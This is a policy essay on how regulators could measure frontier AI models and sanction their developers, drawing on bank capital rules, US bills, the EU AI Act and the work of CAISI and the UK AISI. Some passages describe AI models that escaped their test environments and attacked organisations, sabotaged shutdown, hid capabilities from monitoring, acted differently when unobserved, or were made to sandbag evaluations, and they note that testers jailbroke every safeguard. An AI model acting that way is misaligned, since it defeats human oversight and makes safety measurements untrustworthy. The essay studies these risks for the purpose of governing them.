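A regulator still has some discretion. It can treat a bank as if it were one category lower when examiners find unsafe practices. It can also delay a receivership, but only if it documents why another course would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees.

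The main weakness is that banks calculate the ratios from their own books, and a failing bank is often slow to admit that its loans have gone bad. A 2011 GAO study found that every bank that had entered the process for lack of capital and then failed since 2008 had cost the insurance fund money, which the law was supposed to prevent. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because its ratios left out losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

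Regulators can also distort the measurements. The Treasury's inspector general found that in 2008 an official let the lender IndyMac count $18 million it received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank above the 10% threshold, but it failed in July.

### A ladder for frontier AI

Both ladders mostly separate protective measures from punishment. A white finding leads to more inspection and a low capital ratio leads to limits on growth, while fines for misconduct generally follow separate rules. The same separation makes sense for AI, because fining a developer does not by itself make its model less dangerous.

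The lowest step is a request for information. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join Energy Department testing before deployment and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that refused would face daily fines. Because the fines are for refusing the test, not failing it, they could be imposed before anyone agrees on what a score means.

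The next step is required mitigation, which could mean stronger filters, tighter security or a delay. Dario Amodei proposed one version in a legislative outline published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations California's governor released the same month would let the state cap such self-improvement and would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting their models down.

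The AI Kill Switch Act has the most explicit scale for the more severe sanctions. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists four responses, which regulators would choose between based on the severity of the threat: throttling a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending operations and ordering a complete shutdown. Developers would need to build the controls in advance, because a company that can only turn everything off can't carry out an order to cut off one group of users. The federal government already has a less precise tool in export controls, which the Commerce Department used in 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

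A suspension stops a model from operating for a time, whereas a recall withdraws it after release. Recall is technically easy when the model runs on the developer's own servers, although customers may depend on the model. If anyone can download the weights, recall is close to impossible because copies remain in use. An authority that relies on recall as its last resort therefore has to act before release when a developer plans to publish the weights.

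Fines should depend on conduct. Under the Kill Switch bill, violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company at the bill's revenue floor of $500 million could lose a year's revenue in 25 days of defiance. But for a company earning $50 billion a year, a full year of the maximum ordinary fine comes to about 1.5% of revenue, and it might choose to pay. The EU avoids this problem by capping its fines for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

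None of these proposals spells out what test result would justify each step. A rule for the biology threshold in the Heron example might look like this:

| Response | Evidence about the model | Conduct of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The range of plausible scores includes the threshold | Any |
| Required mitigation | A crossing is more likely than not, and safeguards are weak | Any |
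| Restricted access | A clear crossing, with safeguards adequate only for vetted users | Any |
| Fine | Any score | Skipped the test, hid a result or defied an order |
| Suspension | A clear crossing, and testers defeat every safeguard | Any |
| Recall | The same evidence, for a model already on release | Any |

Heron scored 63 against a threshold of 60, with a plausible range of 57 to 69. That would justify an information request and probably a mitigation requirement, but not suspension.

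### The SAFE AI Act and its missing middle

The SAFE AI Act outline of 19 November 2026 has tools near both ends of this ladder. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties for violations, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Together with the Commerce Secretary's power to block a release, which Hashim and colleagues describe, these tools would give the government strong responses to very bad cases. The published description includes much less about what should follow a moderately worrying result, although the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

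The emergency standard also fits pre-release testing poorly. Suppose evaluators show that Heron would help a novice make a weapon after six months of laboratory work. The danger is serious, but Larkfield's lawyers would say it is not immediate. An official could answer that it becomes immediate on the day of release, because nobody can take back what users learn. Congress could settle this by stating whether a test result alone can meet the standard.

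Other bills define their triggers in similar language. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Kill Switch bill is more concrete, mostly because it applies after an incident has occurred. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the incidents it covers include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and concealment of a capability from monitoring.

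### Legal protection as a reward

Representative Sam Liccardo would use a reward instead of a penalty. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) proposed that CAISI define the industry's best safety practices in each category of risk and identify the models that meet them. A model that met the cybersecurity standard, for example, would earn protection from state-law liability for cybersecurity harms. CAISI would raise the standard as practices improved, so developers would have to keep up with their safest competitors.

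The plan has some appeal for a government that knows little about AI risk. CAISI would only need to identify the best available practices, not decide how safe is safe enough. Developers would also have a reason to volunteer evidence. The reward would be worth more as states pass stricter laws, so the scheme would become stronger without Congress raising any penalty.

However, the safest company in an unsafe industry would still earn the protection. If CAISI made a mistake, people harmed by the model could lose their claim. Liccardo argues that traditional regulation is ineffective because model testing has limited reliability, yet his own scheme needs someone to judge which models are safest. Checking a company's practices may be easier than measuring a model's danger, since an inspector can verify that the company restricts access to its weights without knowing exactly what the model can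 do. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still produce a dangerous model.

Under this plan, CAISI could not fine anyone, but whether a developer faced lawsuits in fifty states would depend on its determination. Those lawsuits could cost the developer far more than most fines. Liccardo seems aware of the pressure this would create, since he wants whistleblower protections and firewalls against political influence.

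### Automatic and discretionary triggers

Liccardo's plan comes close to an automatic trigger, a rule under which a measured result leads to a legal consequence without a further decision. A discretionary trigger lets an official weigh the result and choose what to do.

The case for automatic triggers rests largely on instances in which officials waited too long. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Partly in response, Congress made prompt corrective action compulsory. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later estimated that the savings and loan crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In late 2001, months before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February.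 The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

An AI regulator would face stronger pressure of this kind. A suspension could cost a developer billions, disrupt thousands of customers and, in the view of some officials, help China. If the suspension worked, no one would see the danger it had averted. An enforcer with full discretion could receive an alarming report and quietly do nothing.

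But an automatic trigger gives power to whoever does the measuring. If the law suspended any model that scored above 80%, choosing a harness on which Astra scores 99.9% instead of 62.7% would amount to ordering a suspension. The evaluator would hold the power to sanction in practice, even if a statute described it as purely technical, so separating the two bodies on paper would achieve little. The evaluator would also attract the lobbying and lawsuits that come with that power, without the hearings and rights of appeal that normally constrain an enforcer.

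Automatic rules also need a stable measure. Banks have reported capital for generations, but many of the methods an AI law would use have not been written yet. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including its severe-risk evaluations, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If legislators write a trigger into law today, regulators could be enforcing a bad test for years.

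A testing delay can also trigger an outcome automatically. If a developer may release its model whenever the evaluator misses a deadline, an understaffed evaluator approves models by default. If the developer has to wait until testing ends, the same staff shortage blocks the release. A legislature has to choose one of these defaults or allow the evaluator a limited extension.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a middle course for models that companies use internally, adapted from bank regulation. One of its measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do by multiplying three quantities:

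effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A high result would bring tighter controls, such as isolation from networks or more frequent audits. Controls would also tighten when experts had spent too few hours testing a model, so a developer could not benefit from keeping evaluators out. An hour of testing through the public interface would count for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's weights, although Mehta presents these values as placeholders.

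The formula measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so a model's score can fall even if the model doesn't change. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 2 × 10^26. If a competitor then builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. An absolute scale would avoid this, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

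Mehta would leave some decisions to officials rather than formulas. For controls that respond to the industry's overall pace, an official body would have to publicly address a published index but could depart from it. Mehta calls this "guided discretion", after the way regulators adjust bank capital requirements when credit grows quickly. A similar rule for individual models could require the enforcer to act on an evaluator's report within, say, ten days or publish its reasons for not acting. The enforcer would still decide whether to act, but it could not ignore the report unnoticed.

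How automatic a step should be depends on how much harm it would do if it were a mistake. An information request or a short delay does little harm and can be reversed, so an uncertain score can reasonably trigger it without a further decision. A recall does more harm and can't be reversed, so an official should have to defend it. Prompt corrective action in banking takes nearly the opposite approach, applying its most rigid rule to its most severe sanction. But a bank with almost no capital left is close to insolvency by definition, while no AI test score comes that close to proving the harm it is meant to indicate.

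### Manipulation around sharp steps

A sharp step in the sanction makes small differences in the score worth a lot of money. Suppose scoring 60 instead of 59 costs a developer $300 million in delay. The developer can lower its score by up to three points, perhaps by training the model to refuse some kinds of test question, at a cost of $80 million including the risk of getting caught. A developer that expects to score between 60 and 62 would gain $220 million by doing so. One that expects to score 75 would gain nothing, because three points would not get it below the threshold. Manipulation therefore concentrates just above the threshold, where honest measurement is also least certain. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found this pattern among carmakers in 2012, with fuel-economy ratings clustering just on the favourable side of the points where the tax changed.

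If the $300 million is instead divided into five steps of $60 million each, five points apart, the same three-point manipulation can avoid at most one step. It would cost the developer $80 million to save $60 million, so the developer has no reason to cheat. Staged release can provide such steps for AI, with access going first to vetted testers and then to progressively larger groups. A guard band does not have this effect, because it moves the single large step to a different score without dividing it.

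Repeating a test is an easier way to get a result below a threshold. If a model has a 30% chance of passing on any one attempt, three independent attempts give it about a 66% chance of passing at least once. The rules should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

Triggers based on incidents create an incentive to hide incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the FRONTIER Act, points out that a developer could report fewer escape attempts because it trained its model not to try, or because the model tries only when nobody is watching. Regulators would see the same fall in reports either way.

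Averaging can also make a step in sanctions less sharp. If the sanction depends on the mean of a model's last four tests, taking four points off one result lowers the mean by only one point. Mehta favours such trailing measures partly because they are harder to game, but an average responds slowly when capability jumps, so the proposal lets a single dangerous result tighten controls at once. That exception restores a sharp step and a reason to manipulate the test. The incentive stays small only if the immediate response is tolerable for the developer, such as a short hold while someone repeats the measurement.

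## One body that measures and sanctions

The European Union gives almost every step, from measurement to sanction, to a single authority. Under the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose AI model, find that its developer has broken the rules, demand changes, have the model withdrawn and fine the company. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of this work. The EU is therefore the closest thing to a working combined body for frontier AI, although its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026 and it has so far relied on the mildest of them.

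### A model's route through the AI Act

Suppose Larkfield trained Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it in Europe. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

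Article 52 lets Larkfield argue, with its notification, that Heron should be an exception to the label, perhaps because an inefficient training run used a lot of computing and produced a mediocre model. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also apply the label to a model below the computing threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. A company whose model it labels this way must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and may well have released a newer model by then.

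A panel of outside scientists, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk label. According to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, an alert needs at least a simple majority. The Commission may respond with any of its powers but doesn't have to.

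The usual first step is a request for documents or information under Article 91. If the answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Its procedural rules from July 2026, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, let evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make Larkfield switch off logging, so that it can't record the test questions and train its next model on them.

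When it picks an expert, the Commission has to consider any owners or staff the expert shares with AI companies, the expert's contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments by the Commission. Larkfield can object to an expert, but the Commission rules on the objection, and the evidence must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria.

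After the test, Article 93 lets the Commission request that Larkfield comply with the Act, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mitigation requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but a recall, which is far more drastic, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the Commission has to work out how much stronger. Larkfield can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

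Article 94 gives Larkfield the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. The Commission must state its exact grounds and allow at least ten working days for a reply, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, it must send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes, and give access to its file. Larkfield's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents if they keep them confidential. But they have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, so Larkfield might never learn, for example, that two AI Office evaluators had argued by email about whether Heron's volunteers were too well educated.

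Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. Larkfield, which has worldwide turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to 3% of that, or €60 million. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access for a test or ignoring a request to recall the model, but not for a dangerous test result. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

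All of this could take months, so the procedural rules also allow interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show urgency and a prima facie infringement, meaning a breach that appears to exist on a first look at the evidence. If Larkfield had met every duty and a test still showed that Heron was very dangerous, the Commission could not use an interim measure and would have to rely on Article 93. A developer might also challenge the power to impose interim measures, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention it and the Commission introduced it in its own procedural rules.

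### What the Commission has done since August

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers if those discussions fell short. The procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

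The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

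Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. On 11 September, a spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised that possibility over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had admitted that officials learned of some cases from the press.

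In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, for this reason, experts think the Act doesn't apply. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told the press the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

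Until a court rules, the Commission also interprets the limits of its own powers. It has a reason to interpret them broadly, since under a narrow reading it could do little about some of the year's most serious AI incidents. Its reading may still be right, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not its developer has released it.

### American proposals

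In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act comes close to creating a combined body. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes that no frontier model reach the public until someone has judged it safe to release. CAISI could test each model and make that decision, which would make it a combined body, or licensed private companies could do the vetting. Sexton does not choose between the two.

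Sexton likes the simplicity of the CAISI route and expects CAISI to get classified information more easily than a private company would. One main drawback is delay, since frontier models come out every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. The other is political, since a White House that controlled releases could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Sexton therefore wants decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

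Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a blueprint in August 2026 that looks at first like another combined body. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government tests models, inspects companies and alone imposes binding consequences. But ARI explicitly leaves open whether one agency or several would do these jobs. The blueprint also changes over time, if a good market in private evaluators develops:

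| Phase | Who checks that developers follow their safety frameworks | Who sanctions | Resulting design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government | The government | Combined if one agency does both jobs, separated if two do |
| 2 | The government and an accredited company that the developer picks | The government | Part public testing, part accredited |
| 3 | Mainly two accredited companies, one picked by the developer and one by the government | The government | Mostly accredited evaluators under a public enforcer |

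In every phase, the government would run some of the tests and decide whether each framework was strict enough. So ARI's plan is better described as public control over sanctions than as a combined body.

ARI would also limit emergency powers. Senior officials in offices named by statute could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Another provision has no such limit. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. In a combined agency, evaluators could therefore keep a model off the market just by continuing to disagree with its developer.

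### The case for combining the jobs

The first advantage is that less information gets lost. An evaluator who watched forty volunteers use Heron knows things that a report may leave out, such as that three of them got round the filter on the last afternoon. In a combined body, the official making the decision can ask the evaluator. However, sharing an employer doesn't guarantee that people talk to each other. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2009 that two of its offices had examined Bernard Madoff's firm at about the same time without knowing about each other, until examiners learned of the overlap from Madoff.

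A combined body should also be faster, because it doesn't have to refer the case to a second agency whose staff must then learn it. The EU's record offers little support for this so far. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still assessing written answers. This is weak evidence against combination, because the Commission's powers were new and its jurisdiction was in doubt, but it suggests that legal uncertainty can cause more delay than a referral. Two agencies could also act quickly if the law gave the enforcer a deadline.

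Expertise is scarce as well. Before the AI Office's powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A separate enforcer would need some people who could question a test report, and even eight would equal a fifth of the Office's safety staff. This seems a strong argument for combining the two roles when an agency is small. The argument weakens as budgets grow. A measuring body could also lend experts to a separate enforcer, although the enforcer would then depend partly on the people whose work it is meant to question.

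Finally, an enforcer knows what evidence it will need. An agency that expects a dispute over a borderline score can order a larger test from the start. Researchers who don't have to enforce the rules may prefer to study a more interesting question. But an agency that tests mainly for what it can prove in court may neglect dangers the law doesn't cover, including any that should lead to a new threshold.

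### The case against

In a combined body, the people who investigate a company also judge whether their own investigation was sound. Joshua Wright, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed out in 2015 that over nearly twenty years the FTC had ruled for its own staff in every case it decided after an internal trial, even when its administrative judge had sided with the company. Defenders can reply that the commissioners approve only strong cases. That probably explains part of the record but not all of it, since appeal courts overturned several of these decisions. American law permits the arrangement. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board could investigate a doctor and then rule on his licence, because combining the two roles is not enough to prove bias.

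A second worry is that the agency will bias its measurements, which it could do without falsifying anything. An agency that feared a lawsuit could count Astra's refusals on the tacit-knowledge test as failures, which would keep the model below the threshold. One that had already announced a crackdown could count them as correct. The best safeguard is to fix the scoring method in advance, which a combined body can do as easily as a separate one. It is harder to stop the agency from deciding not to test a model at all.

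Combining the two roles also means that a developer or a president who captures the agency controls both the measurement and the sanction. Splitting the agency helps only against some kinds of capture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of capturing any one agency. If a sanction needs the agreement of two independent agencies, the developer can block it by capturing either, so its chance of success rises to 19%. But a president who wants to punish a disfavoured company would have to capture both, so if the chance for each is also 10%, the chance of success falls from 10% to 1%. People who mostly fear weak enforcement should therefore find the capture argument much less persuasive than people who mostly fear political abuse.

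### Separation inside one agency

American administrative law has a standard way of handling the problem of agencies judging their own work. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise those who do, but may testify at the public hearing. The administrative judge who hears the evidence may not be supervised by the investigators or consult anyone privately about disputed facts.

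For Heron, this means the evaluator could explain the test at a hearing, where Larkfield's lawyers could ask questions, but could not brief the deciding official privately. The official could get technical advice only from colleagues who had not worked on the case. That makes the decision fairer but loses some of the advantages of combining the two roles. Information again has to be handed over formally, and an agency with six biology experts might have to keep two of them away from the test so they could advise later.

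The Act's protection also has gaps that matter for AI. It applies only when another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, so it would not automatically cover an emergency order. It also exempts applications for initial licences, and the Act's definition of a licence covers most kinds of official approval. If Congress required CAISI to approve each model before release, the same people could probably test the model and decide whether to approve it, unless Congress wrote a stricter rule. An agency's commissioners are exempt too, which is why members of the FTC can approve a complaint and later rule on it. The judges' independence is also in doubt, because the Justice Department said in February 2025 that it considered their layered protections against dismissal unconstitutional.

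The EU's procedural rules for AI do not require a comparable separation between the officials who evaluate a model and those who propose a fine. In competition cases, the Commission uses a hearing officer from outside the investigating department to protect companies' procedural rights. Its AI rules provide for no such officer, although the Commission could add one without creating a new agency.

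### The Red Book

Regulators of toxic chemicals faced a similar argument in the early 1980s. Industry groups complained that agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adjusted their science to fit the rules they wanted, and proposed moving the scientific work to a central panel. Congress arranged for the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the idea. Its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, became known as the Red Book.

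The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance could do, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. It recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct in concept, but advised against moving assessment to another organisation. Assessment involves many choices that science can't settle, such as how to estimate the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats. A separate panel would have to make the same choices, and would be further from the officials who had to use its answers.

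Instead, the committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to have independent scientists review it before major decisions. It also recommended a new board to develop common guidelines for the choices that science leaves open. For Heron, the evaluators would publish the score of 63, its range and their method. The officials would explain in a separate document why that result justified a sixty-day delay. Larkfield could then tell whether it disagreed with the measurement or with the policy.

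The Red Book is good evidence that moving the scientists to a separate body would not by itself remove policy judgments from the science. It is less helpful on sanctions because its committee was mainly concerned with rules for whole industries, where an agency has less reason to defend an accusation against a particular company. Outside scientists could also check a chemical assessment by reanalysing published animal studies, but they can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless someone gives them access. An AI agency that followed the Red Book would also need to arrange that access.

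### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American body that combined both roles could not impose every fine itself, as the EU can. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed on a hedge fund manager through an internal trial. The Court held, six to three, that someone accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks a civil penalty. It reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish and that the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

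The effect on AI fines would depend on the offence. A fine for lying about test results closely resembles a fine for fraud, but a fine for skipping a mandatory evaluation has no obvious common-law equivalent. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had let an agency impose penalties of this second kind, for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and *Jarkesy* narrowed that precedent without overruling it. Lower courts then disagreed about penalties imposed by the Federal Communications Commission. In 2025, one appeal court threw out a $57 million penalty against AT&T, while another upheld a $47 million penalty against Verizon because the company could have refused to pay and demanded a jury when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases.

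Congress can avoid the problem by requiring an AI agency to sue for fines in federal court. *Jarkesy* dealt with penalties meant to punish, so the agency could probably still order a delay or refuse to approve a model, since those actions protect the public. The agency would then measure risk and impose protective restrictions itself, while a court would decide on fines. Even then, *Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets a company challenge an agency's structure in court before the agency has finished its case, which gives developers another way to delay enforcement.

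The Constitution also limits how far Congress can protect a regulator from the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without good cause. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single director. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let the president's dismissal of two labour officials stand while their cases continued, partly because it thought they probably exercised considerable executive power. That September, it also let his dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, stand while her case continued. In December, it heard argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

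However much of the old rule survives *Slaughter*, Congress can't count on protecting an agency's head from removal by the President if the agency blocks models, because blocking a product is plainly an executive act. CAISI has no such protection now because it is part of the Commerce Department. A body that only measured and reported would have a better argument for protection, though it might still lose. Congress could also protect the measurements more directly by requiring evaluators to send their results to congressional committees and the Secretary at the same time.

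## A public measurer separate from the enforcer

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models but cannot impose sanctions. Neither country has given another authority the job of acting on the results.

### How the two evaluators work

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, within its science ministry. The institute has no legal right to see a model. It gets access before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its staff test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, help with biology and chemistry, and act without supervision. They also try to break the models' safeguards. They report their findings to the developer so that it can fix weaknesses before release, and they publish some results.

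The institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The institute took care to present these findings as evidence, not policy recommendations. If it found that Heron would help novices make a weapon, it could tell Larkfield and British ministers, but Britain has no frontier AI law under which anyone could order Larkfield to wait.

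CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also depends on agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the models' underlying ability. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through a taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American developers were participating but that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing.

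This weak legal position soon mattered. In April, the White House had pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* describes a resignation, but Khanna's (2026) congressional letter to the Commerce Department cites reports that the White House ousted him too.

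In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI had not resumed publication by November, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's article that gives the centre a longer name. So although CAISI is separate from any enforcer, it is not independent of the president. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that American vetting of AI models has little effect on real outcomes.

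### The June 2026 executive order

Officials halted CAISI's reports while they carried out *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and according to Hindustan Times, some officials were upset because they thought CAISI was already doing this work.

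Developers can volunteer to have their models assessed. The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the government may see the model well before the public does. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

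The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the government would need some other power to stop a developer that declined to take part or released a model after a worrying result. One such power is export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models that same month.

The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. In November, the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had implemented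 the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do independent assessments, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Separating measurement from sanctions therefore still leaves open who should check the threshold. An NSA director who wanted early access to more models could lower the threshold without outsiders finding out.

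### OpenAI's blueprint and the problem of capacity

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published the day Trump signed the order, is the clearest proposal for a measurer with no power to sanction. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed, then recommend mitigations. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

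Under this plan, Larkfield could receive a report that Heron would help novices make a weapon, publish it with a page explaining why it disagreed, and release Heron the same day. Larkfield would risk bad publicity, and perhaps lawsuits if someone got hurt. OpenAI's plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation, which gives developers a commercial reason to have their models evaluated but little reason to do well.

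CAISI would work to a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that the requirement therefore binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Khan compares the result to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement attached.

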